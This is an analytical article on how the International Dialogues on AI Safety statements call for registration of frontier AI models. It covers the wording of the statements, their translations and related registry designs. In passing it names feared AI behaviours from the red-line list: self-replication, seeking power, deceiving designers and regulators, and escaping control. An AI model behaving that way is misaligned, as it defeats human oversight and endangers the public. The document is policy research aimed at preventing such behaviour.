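# Registration of frontier AI models in the International Dialogues on AI Safety consensus statements

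## The dialogues and what it means to register a model

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where senior scientists from China and the West, and specialists in law and policy, discuss how advanced AI could do extreme harm and what governments should do about it. Each meeting produces a short consensus statement. In the first three statements, from 2023 and 2024, the signatories ask governments to register the most advanced AI models, which means keeping an official record of them.

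Four scientists convened the first of the five meetings held so far. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, has joined them since the second meeting.

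| Meeting | Dates | Place | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Risks from advanced AI, and how to regulate it |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Red lines: things no AI system should do |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance, verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | AI systems that deceive people or escape their control |
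| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, though some accounts, including Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, place the meeting at Bletchley Park. The mistake is understandable, since the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley at the start of November 2023. The date often given for the meeting, 31 October, is the date of the statement. In that day's release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the organisers say the meeting took place "earlier this month".

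### Who runs the meetings, and how they go

The Oxford meeting's institutional partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley; FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation; and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, started to split off in the second half of 2024. In *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR.AI announced that the split was complete. The two remain close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

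The other hosts vary by location. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, lent its building in Venice, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners in 2025. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026) names the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host in London. It also prints the full London statement, which has no clause on registration.

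The Forum is an American non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, which matters because its statements propose legal duties for those labs. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant page lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The three meetings whose statements called for registration all took place before those grants, so other sources funded them.

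Governments hear the result of each dialogue, but they do not negotiate it or have to answer for it. The two-day Beijing meeting was fairly typical. On the first day the scientists compared research agendas and possible regulatory regimes in closed discussion and agreed a statement. On the second they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company chief executives. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name any of them. In Venice the first day covered early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes and verification. Policymakers arrived on the second day, received the statement, and discussed with the scientists how to carry it out. In Shanghai the participants also took their finished text to Chinese officials and technology executives. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)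 describes three days of drafting and signing in London.

### What an unofficial dialogue can and cannot do

Diplomats call formal talks between governments "track I" and unofficial talks between people from rival countries "track II". *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is in effect a manual for track II meetings on AI. It came out on the same day as the Oxford statement, and Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so it is a decent guide to what the organisers hoped for, though it is also advocacy for such meetings.

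Participants in track II may have close contacts in government, but they speak for themselves, so they can discuss ideas freely, particularly if everyone agrees not to reveal who said what. They can work out the details of a policy before any official has to take a position on it. If they publish a joint text, readers in Washington and Beijing learn that experts on the other side share the worry. Guest and colleagues hoped this would weaken a familiar excuse for doing nothing, that the rival won't reciprocate.

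The Pugwash conferences are repeatedly cited as a precedent for the dialogues. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet over the danger of nuclear weapons, and two years later about thirty did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The conferences continued through the Cold War and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels credits them with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He is not a neutral source, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. The conferences' influence is also hard to test because treaties have many causes. Guest and colleagues are more careful, saying only that networks of experts seem to have helped with nuclear arms control.

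Guest and colleagues also describe Pugwash's problems. It lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought biased towards communism. Some groups dismissed the conferences as too friendly to the Communists and others as too hostile. The Johnson administration avoided involvement because it feared political attacks at home. Visa trouble kept some scientists from attending. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than American participants had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected the same of Chinese participants in AI dialogues. A scientist with such ties can carry a message to the leadership but may have less freedom in what to say.

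Another of their precedents, the 1975 Asilomar conference, may be more instructive for a proposal like registration. Biologists met in California to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms together. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement, and similar bodies in other countries did the same. So scientists' recommendations can become rules fairly directly if an agency with the power to make rules wants them. IDAIS has no such agency ready to adopt its recommendations, and it needs governments that distrust each other to act on them.

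Former officials and experts from the United States and China also discuss semiconductors and other topics in a series of dialogues separate from IDAIS. The eighth round produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). IDAIS differs in its focus on extreme risk and in the number of leading AI scientists who take part.

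### Who signs

Most signatories are academics, from Tsinghua, Berkeley, Toronto, Oxford and a few dozen other places. Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, and none of them gave as an affiliation a company that trains frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day. (HongJiang Zhang chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which does train large models, but with state money.)

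People from AI companies first signed in Beijing: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, as did Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The International Dialogues on AI Safety list for Shanghai includes Bowman again, along with Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. Nobody on the first four lists gives OpenAI, Google or Meta as an affiliation, which is a large gap in a text about what frontier developers should have to do.

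Some signatories work in or near government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. So did Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who has advised the Chinese government on AI governance. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, signed in Shanghai, as did his colleague Hu Naying. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is a serving regulator, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority. Because she and the policymakers on the second day took part, the label "track II" fits a little loosely. Guest and colleagues would call a meeting that includes officials in an unofficial capacity "track 1.5". No one on the first four lists gives a current post in the American or British government.

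None of these signatures binds an employer. The lists name individuals and their jobs, but by the usual track II convention each person speaks in a personal capacity. Zhang Peng signed in Beijing without committing Zhipu to register its models, and Ong's signature did not commit Singapore to setting up a register. The Oxford release gives no affiliation for one signatory, Karine Perset of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A consensus statement is evidence of what a particular group of well-placed people could agree to say in public, but it creates no legal duties.

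### Registration, notification and licensing

To illustrate what they agreed to ask for, suppose a company called Larkfield wants to build a language model called Osprey. It needs a training run, the computation that produces a model from data. Thousands of chips process an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to improve its predictions.

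Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Say that Larkfield uses 10,000 chips, that each gets through 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that the run lasts 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Then the total is

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

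Suppose that the law in Larkfield's country sets a compute threshold, attaching a duty to any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so Osprey crosses the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, on the twenty-ninth day. Larkfield can calculate this from its plans before the run starts.

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability. For example, the law might cover any model that can guide an untrained person through a set of laboratory procedures that untrained people otherwise fail. This is much closer to what people are worried about. But before training Osprey, Larkfield can't test it and can only forecast what it will be able to do.

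Under **notification**, the company must tell the authority about the model once the threshold applies. Larkfield sends in a form on day twenty-nine, an official files it, and the process may end there. If Larkfield sells a copy to a hospital group six months later and another firm retrains a second copy, the authority may not hear about either.

Under **registration**, the authority keeps a record in which Osprey's entry must state who trained it, how large the training run was, and perhaps what the safety tests found. Lawmakers can require Larkfield to keep the entry up to date, and the hospital group and the other firm to register their versions as well. Officials can then look up which powerful models are in the country and who holds them. Registration does not require Larkfield to wait for anyone to approve Osprey.

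Under **licensing**, Larkfield must apply to the authority and wait for approval before it starts training. The authority can refuse, set conditions, or ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to train or deploy.

Real laws blur these lines. If it is illegal to use an unregistered model and officials may reject an application that worries them, the register is in effect a licence. A notification scheme whose staff keep every form in a searchable database is close to being a register. China's filing procedure (*beian*) is also hard to classify, because the provider of a public-facing service submits documents, as for a register, but must also pass a security assessment before launch. It is therefore more useful to check whether the developer can go ahead without an answer, and whether anyone has to keep the record current, than to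 rely on what the law is called.

Licensing was already being discussed when IDAIS began. Guest and colleagues suggested it as a topic for dialogues like these, in a package with safety tests before deployment and the tracking of large computing clusters. The Oxford signatories used the word "registration", but they also wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators about safety, which is much closer to a licence.

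### Three kinds of government response

Governments have done a lot about advanced AI since October 2023, but a measure that resembles an IDAIS proposal did not necessarily result from it. This section therefore distinguishes three kinds of response.

An **acknowledgement** is a reference to an IDAIS statement by a government or an official. It can be weak, like the enthusiasm that the organisers reported from Beijing, or strong, like a citation in a policy document, though even a strong one shows only that an official had read the statement.

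A **parallel measure** is a law or policy that resembles the proposal but has no documented link to it. One example is a declaration of 21 September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called on UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. It would help to set standards and enable verification, and states would meet when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The Venice signatories, who included a Singaporean regulator, had asked for an international body two years before, and their statement might have been one influence among many. But the newspaper names the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister as the initiators, and reports that the text pointed to recent cases of AI systems going rogue. Without a document or a participant to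 connect it to Venice, the declaration counts as parallel. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to the IDAIS proposal, did not join it.

Finally, a government may adopt a policy that goes **against the proposal**, for instance by repealing a duty to report large training runs or by stopping local authorities from creating one. Here too, the policy may not be a response to IDAIS. A minister who cancels a reporting rule to help industry sets the proposal back, but may do so without knowing about IDAIS.

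## What the statements say about registration

The call for registration takes up one sentence of the Oxford statement, two sentences of the Beijing statement, and a few words in two lists in the Venice statement. Because the text is so short, single words affect its meaning a good deal, and the signatories changed most of them from one meeting to the next.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the Oxford statement in English and Chinese. The Beijing statement is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 March 2024. The Venice statement is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, dated 8 September 2024.

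| | Oxford | Beijing | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to register | The "creation, sale or use" of models, including open-source copies and derivatives | AI models and training runs | Models |
| Threshold | "A certain capability threshold" | "Certain compute or capability thresholds" | None for registration |
| Who registers | Not stated; presumably whoever creates, sells or uses the model | Not stated | Not stated |
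| Who sets up the scheme | Each government, in domestic regulation | Each country, "immediately" | States, with an international body to ensure that they do |
| Purpose | Visibility into emerging risks | Visibility into the most advanced AI within a country's borders, and levers against dangerous models | Preparation for emergencies |
| What happens next | Nothing in the clause itself; separate duties on audits, risk assessments and proof of safety | Governments can stem the distribution and operation of dangerous models | Nothing in the clause itself; separate measures include incident reports, tripwires and safety cases |

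### What goes on the register

At Oxford, the signatories recommended registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a threshold. Taken literally, this means Larkfield would register when it creates the imaginary model Osprey and again when it sells a copy to the hospital group. The hospital group would also register because it uses the copy.

The text leaves unclear what counts as "use" of a model. The signatories probably had in mind organisations that run a model on their own machines or build it into a service, since a literal reading would require millions of chatbot users to register.

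The Oxford clause also covers "open-source copies and derivatives". Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can copy, run and alter the model. If Larkfield released Osprey this way, and ten thousand people downloaded it and two hundred of them retrained it, the Oxford wording would require all those copies and retrained versions to be on the register. The signatories did not define "derivative". A retrained copy surely counts, but a smaller model that another company trained on Osprey's answers might not. It is also unclear whether a derivative too weak to reach the threshold itself needs an entry.

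In the next paragraph of the same statement, the signatories want the law to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, "including all copies". Officials can't shut down copies they don't know about, so a register of copies would make this rule more practical, though the signatories did not connect the two passages.

Five months later in Beijing, the signatories dropped copies, derivatives, sale and use from the clause and wanted countries to register "AI models and training runs". Adding training runs makes the duty apply earlier. Oxford's "creation" may well include training, but a capability threshold is hard to apply until there is a model to test. Under the Beijing wording, Larkfield could have to register the run with the authority while Osprey is still in training.

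The Beijing signatories may still have cared about copies. They wanted governments to see the most advanced AI "in their borders" and to be able to stem its distribution if it proved dangerous, and an official who knows only about the original can't do either very well. But these are aims, and the clause attaches no duty to them, so a government could carry it out fully without asking the hospital group for anything.

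The Venice statement gives even less detail on registration. The words "model registration" appear twice, both times in a list, with no explanation of which models they cover. The registration clause no longer mentions training runs, but in a later passage on research, the signatories hope that new verification methods will one day let states check each other's "declarations of significant training runs". A state can declare only the runs it knows about, so this seems to assume some kind of domestic record, which the signatories no longer expressly requested.

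### Thresholds

The Oxford statement bases registration on a capability threshold. The Beijing statement refers to "compute or capability thresholds", which could mean that a model must be registered once it passes either kind of threshold, or that each country may choose which kind to use.

Suppose a competitor of Larkfield trains a model called Kestrel with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold, and Kestrel can guide an untrained person through those laboratory procedures. Kestrel would go on the register if passing either threshold is enough, but not if its home country was free to choose between them and chose compute alone.

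The Venice statement also describes thresholds for safety cases and testing, which are separate from registration thresholds. Above "specified thresholds" of capability, a developer has to make a safety case before deploying a model. The statement also describes "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability which suggest that a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Limited testing is enough below those levels, but above them states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment.

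The statements set no threshold for registration. Read literally, the Venice clause would have states register every model, however small. The signatories presumably meant to leave the threshold to governments or to the new international body. It would be reasonable to set it lower than the one for safety cases, since an authority needs to know that a model exists before it can ask whether the model is dangerous. This is an inference, though, and a government could use a single threshold for both duties without contradicting the text.

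None of the three statements includes a numerical threshold, and none specifies an amount of FLOP, a test or a score.

### Who registers, and with whom

The Beijing clause begins "We should immediately implement domestic registration". The signatories had no power to do this, so "we" must mean governments, or perhaps humanity in general. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, classes the Beijing and Venice statements as applying mainly to governments rather than the private sector. That seems right for registration, because each clause calls for governments to have a scheme and leaves them to decide who must register.

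The signatories were also vague about who would keep the register. At Oxford they referred only to "governments" and "relevant authorities". In Venice they were more specific and wanted each state to develop an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. Many countries already had an AI safety institute, or something like one, for testing, research and standards. The signatories praised these institutes and asked states to fund them properly, but added that states "must go further". The keeper of the register might therefore be an institute with new powers or a new body.

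At Oxford the signatories placed registration under "domestic regulation", and in Beijing they called it "domestic registration". The Venice signatories also wanted an international body that "would ensure" that states adopt a minimal set of preparations, with model registration first on the list. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the meeting, the national authorities would meet, work out the measures together and commit to them through international agreements.

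The Venice statement uses the strong word "ensure" for a body that does not exist, and offers little to support it. The signatories suggested that states could enforce standards on each other through incentives and penalties, such as conditions on market access, but only for the safety-case system and only "over time". Their opening request was also milder than "ensure", saying that the international community "should consider setting up" the agreements and institutions. In Beijing, they had called for immediate registration.

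### What governments could do with the register

The Oxford register is meant only to give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". Stronger measures appear nearby but are separate from registration. Governments would monitor large data centres and track incidents. Independent auditors would check frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would give the authorities their risk assessments, their policies for managing risk, and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. They would also have to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross red lines, before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training as well.

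At Oxford the signatories had left the red lines for others to define. In Beijing they drew up a list of five, which they called non-exhaustive:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
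- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines.

The Beijing register was supposed to help enforce the statement's red lines. Besides visibility, registration should give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A record alone does not provide those levers. If a developer registers a model and officials find the entry alarming, they need the legal power to suspend the model, restrict it or order its withdrawal. So the Beijing signatories must have wanted the register either to carry such powers or to inform another agency that has them.

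The shift from monitoring in the Oxford statement to intervention in the Beijing statement is smaller than their sentences on registration suggest, because the Oxford statement had already called elsewhere for shutdown powers and for proof that satisfies regulators. The Beijing statement kept the burden of proof on developers, who might meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. It also called for countries to adopt globally aligned requirements, with access to world markets as the incentive.

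By Venice, most of the detail had moved to the safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. They said what it should cover, who should audit it and how monitoring should continue after release. They gave no such detail for registration, but listed it alongside disclosures, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", a term they left undefined but which normally means a warning sign that triggers a response agreed in advance. A register could help in an emergency by letting officials look up who holds the model causing trouble, though the signatories did not spell this out.

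### What the signatories never specified

The largest gap is that the statements don't specify what a register entry should contain. An entry could give only a model's name and its owner's address, or it could include the training computation, the location of every copy and the full results of the safety tests. The Oxford signatories wanted the authorities to receive risk assessments and predictions of behaviour, which would fit naturally in a register, but they made this a separate duty. In Venice they added "disclosures" without specifying what should be disclosed.

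The statements also specify no penalty for failing to register. The Beijing and Venice texts include incentives and conditions on market access, but these concern compliance with global standards. If Larkfield failed to register, a fine, a ban on sales or a written warning would all be compatible with the wording.

The statements do not say how the register would be kept confidential, although competitors and foreign intelligence services would be very interested in a record of how the leading companies train their models. The Venice signatories knew that secrecy mattered, since they called for research into "privacy-preserving and secure verification methods", but those methods were for checking claims. The signatories did not say whether the public could read the register, or whether the American and Chinese governments would show each other their entries.

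The statements also leave unclear what should happen to models that already exist when a law takes effect. The Oxford wording is clearer on this than the later ones, because a duty on "sale or use" would naturally cover an old model that people still sell and use. The Beijing text could be read either way, because the model's training run is over but the model may still be among the most advanced in the country. The Venice text gives no indication.

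Some of this vagueness is to be expected in a consensus statement. Twenty or thirty people with different politics had a few days to agree on a short text, and any figure or penalty would have given someone a reason not to sign. But without those details, governments could pass very different laws and all claim to follow the recommendation.

### The Chinese texts

The Chinese versions of the statements, which may be the only ones readers in Beijing know, do not match the English everywhere. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a news item from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), prints the Venice statement in both languages and labels the English the original and the Chinese an official translation. The Oxford release prints both versions without indicating which takes precedence.

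The Chinese version of the Oxford clause faithfully renders "mandatory registration" as 强制注册 (*qiangzhi zhuce*, "compulsory registration"), but it has 人工智能系统 ("AI systems") where the English has "models". Engineers usually use "model" for the trained set of parameters and "system" for the product around it, with its filters, tools and user interface. If Larkfield builds Osprey into thirty products, a register of models might have one entry and a register of systems might have thirty. The difference in wording should not be read as a policy disagreement, however, because the same Chinese sentence also contains the phrase "model use" (模型使用), and the English text also switches between "models" and "systems".

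The English and Chinese versions of the Oxford statement differ more substantively on safety demonstrations. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines. In Chinese, they must (必须) prove this to the regulators "in order to obtain the regulators' approval" (以获得监管机构的批准). A review without a formal decision could satisfy the English wording, whereas the Chinese describes something very like a licence. This difference does not affect the registration requirement, but a Chinese reader would think the proposals as a whole were stricter.

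The Chinese version of the Venice statement translates "model registration" as 模型注册, again using *zhuce*. It translates "disclosure" as 信息披露 ("information disclosure"), the usual term for the disclosures listed companies owe investors. The summary adds the word 制度 ("system"), so that states commit to a registration and disclosure system, which sounds a little more institutional than the English. For the declaration of training runs, the translation uses 申报 (*shenbao*), the verb for declaring income to the tax office or goods to customs. That verb suits a formal statement by one party that another can check.

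The Chinese translation renders "safety case" inconsistently, as "argument" (论证) in one place, "safety case" (安全案例) in another and "safety report" (安全报告) in several more. The English summary says the developer makes its safety case "prior to deploying" the model, but the Chinese summary omits this condition and says the developer does so when the model's capabilities exceed the threshold. The Chinese text does include the requirement of approval before further training or deployment later on.

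Neither the Oxford nor the Venice translation uses 备案 (*beian*), the Chinese legal term for the filing procedure that providers of public AI services go through. In Chinese law, *zhuce* can be a stricter requirement than *beian*. Under China's medical device rules, for example, the maker of a low-risk device only has to file (*beian*), while the maker of a riskier one needs a registration (*zhuce*), which the authorities can refuse. A Chinese lawyer might therefore read "compulsory *zhuce*" as a heavier demand than the existing filing for AI services. But *zhuce* is also the word for opening an account on a website, so the word alone is weak evidence of what the signatories wanted.

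English also blurs the distinction between filing and registration. In Digital Watch's *Open Forum #33 Building an International AI Cooperation Ecosystem*, a summary of a conference session, the Chinese official Qi Xiaoxia counts more than 430 generative AI service models as "registered" in China. She was probably counting filings. A reader who compared that figure with the English text of the Beijing statement could easily conclude, mostly because of the shared word, that China had already done what the scientists asked.

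The translations were still inexact in 2026. The London statement of April 2026, as Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published it, warns in English that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Since the versions can differ on figures like these, a one-word difference in a registration clause is weak evidence of a different intention.

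### After Venice

Registration is not among the main demands of the Shanghai statement of July 2025. The International Dialogues on AI Safety summary lists three: safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and research into systems that are safe by design. The AI Safety in China newsletter's *Special Edition* highlights the red lines and the safe-by-design research.

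The nearest thing to a register is a duty to disclose. According to Geopolitechs (2025), developers should tell governments or other relevant authorities about potential risks once a model reaches a critical threshold, such as the ability to help non-experts make biochemical weapons. This is closer to notification than registration, because a developer would not have to report that a model existed before it became dangerous. The account also includes the international body from Venice, which would bring national safety agencies together to share information about risks and promote common evaluation methods.

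The London signatories addressed the period just before a model's release. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyberattack ability that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delay, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They proposed tiers of oversight for biology, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The relevant authorities would get early access to the riskiest systems, so that developers did not make the important judgements alone. An authority would learn about a powerful model as a by-product of testing it.

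The London statement returns to open-weight models, which the Beijing statement had left out, but takes a different approach. At Oxford the signatories had wanted governments to register copies of these models. In London they stressed that an open-weight release cannot be reversed and argued for testing and delay beforehand. They also asked developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for such models. They said developers should control access to models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities, for example by verifying users' identities. The developer, rather than a public authority, would then hold the list of users.

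Several of the same scientists have backed wider appeals. Bengio and Hinton both signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but has no clause on registering models. A letter of 13 October 2026 from about 400 scientists asks for an international registry of security incidents. That registry would record incidents after they happen, whereas the Oxford and Beijing signatories wanted governments to know about the most capable models beforehand. The two registries would work better together, since investigators who receive an incident report will want to know who else is running the same model.

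## Why the signatories want advanced models registered

Together, the Oxford and Beijing statements give two reasons for registration. Governments can't see which advanced models exist or who has them, and they have no ready way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. The statements cover each reason in only a few words, but some signatories argued the case at much greater length elsewhere.

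### What governments can't see

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made the argument about visibility three months before the Oxford statement, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, which called on countries to start keeping registers. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, later signed the Oxford statement. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the article, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

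At the time, officials knew only what companies chose to disclose about their generative AI models. Each company knew its own models and safety tests but could only guess about its competitors'. Nobody outside the companies knew who was training a more powerful model or who would get to use it. Hadfield and colleagues thought this was undemocratic as well as risky, because executives with a legal duty to their shareholders were deciding for everyone how to test the technology and how fast to release it.

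A register would help officials enforce existing laws. A ban on exporting powerful models to North Korea, for example, is hard to enforce without knowing who has such models. The civil servants who ran the register would also learn about the technology, which would help them write any further rules. And since honest companies would presumably comply with such a light duty, any company that avoided it would deserve a closer look. But officials would notice that a company was missing from the register only if they had another way of finding out about it.

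*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) explains why assessing a model once isn't enough. At least eight of the paper's 25 authors, including all four scientists who convened the first IDAIS meeting, have signed an IDAIS statement. The paper points out that new abilities appear in AI systems without anyone programming them, and that people often discover them only after release. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A report that is accurate when a model launches may therefore be wrong a few months later.

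Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require registration of key information about frontier systems and their data sets "throughout their life cycle". They also ask for whistleblower protections, incident reporting, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. These measures could make up for some of a register's weaknesses. An unusual load on a supercomputer might reveal an unregistered training run, and a whistleblower might expose a false entry.

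Governments also need the information because they can act in ways that companies can't. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) lists enabling such action among the main goals of reporting, along with raising awareness of risks and giving developers an incentive to manage them better. If a model made it much easier to produce a particular poison, for instance, its developer could restrict the model, but only a government could restrict the ingredients and have hospitals stock the antidote.

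### From a list to a lever

The Carnegie article describes a mechanism that could give governments the "levers" the Beijing signatories wanted. Each country would set up a register of large models, with a threshold near or slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence, but would not have to hand over the model itself. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be unlawful, so customers would have good reason to ask a developer for proof of registration. A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures would face substantial penalties, including, "at a minimum, de-registration".

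De-registration is a harsh penalty because nobody may lawfully use a model once its entry is removed. The authority doesn't have to track down every customer, because each has its own legal duty to stop. But Hadfield and colleagues proposed this penalty for companies that mislead the registrar, and they did not think registration had to bring any other substantive requirements at first. If a developer honestly reported an alarming model, their scheme would give officials no clear grounds to remove it.

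Bengio and colleagues think governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, and halt development and deployment if worrying abilities appear. Adding these powers to the Carnegie rule on unregistered models would produce roughly what the Beijing clause describes, and the result would in effect be a licence.

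Hadfield returned to the idea in September 2024, the month of the Venice statement, as a co-author of *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a full design for a national register written in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. The paper cites the Venice dialogue when recommending international talks on aligning countries' registration rules. Enforcement would rely mainly on customers checking that models are registered, much as banks have to verify who their clients are, because this needs fewer inspectors than pursuing developers directly. Fines based on a developer's annual turnover would be the secondary means of enforcement. Anyone could check whether a model was registered, but only approved officials could read the rest of its entry.

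McKernon and colleagues leave out licensing and mandatory safety standards because they think safety testing is still too immature to support them. The register would therefore help indirectly, since officials could use it to find the relevant models if lawmakers later required audits, off switches or, in extreme cases, a pause in development.

### What other industries register

McKernon and colleagues' best evidence that requiring registration is reasonable is that it is common in other industries. Food factories that supply the American market register their name, address and types of food with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA also keeps a database of medical devices, each with a unique identifier, so that it can track them throughout their lives. It collects reports of harm to patients in separate databases.

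Governments impose heavier duties on riskier products. Any company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year in the European Union must register it and provide data on its uses and toxicity. The authorities evaluate these submissions, can restrict a chemical across the EU, and require special authorisation for the most worrying ones. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must disclose who has access to them and how they are secured. Inspectors verify what the laboratories report, and the government runs background checks on key staff.

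These comparisons support the visibility argument better than the lever argument, because the authorities in these industries can also inspect and restrict, while McKernon and colleagues propose starting with only the register.

McKernon and colleagues also surveyed when other industries require registration. A company must register a new drug with the FDA before clinical trials begin, and a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency before manufacturing begins. Nuclear plants go through registration and review from the design stage. The survey concludes that registration should come before a product can harm the public, and for AI models it sets the deadline at public deployment. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do harm earlier, for example if its developer lost control of it during testing, and in the long run they would like governments to have information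 about models still in development. For now they prefer the later deadline because early entries would be less reliable, developers would have to register many models they never release, and governments would need much more capacity to process them all.

### An entry for Osprey

Under this design, Larkfield's entry for the imaginary model Osprey might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield Ltd; registered address, tax number, emergency telephone number |
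| Version and status | Osprey 1.0, on the market since 3 March |
| Openness | Not open to the public; Larkfield runs an online service and sells copies under contract |
| Size | 800 billion parameters, of which 200 billion are active at a time |
| Training computation | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training data | 29 trillion tokens (short pieces of text); text only |
| Design | General type of neural network; number and types of layers |
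| Hardware | Cluster capable of 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second; name of the cloud provider |
| Security | How Larkfield protects the parameters, data and code |
| Tests | Methods and results; for example, Osprey completed three of ten simulated break-ins |
| Functions | Answers questions, drafts documents, writes software |
| Monitoring | Larkfield suspends accounts that appear to be attacking a network |

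(McKernon and colleagues' own example of a threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, would exempt Osprey, but the law in Larkfield's country sets the lower figure of 10²⁵.)

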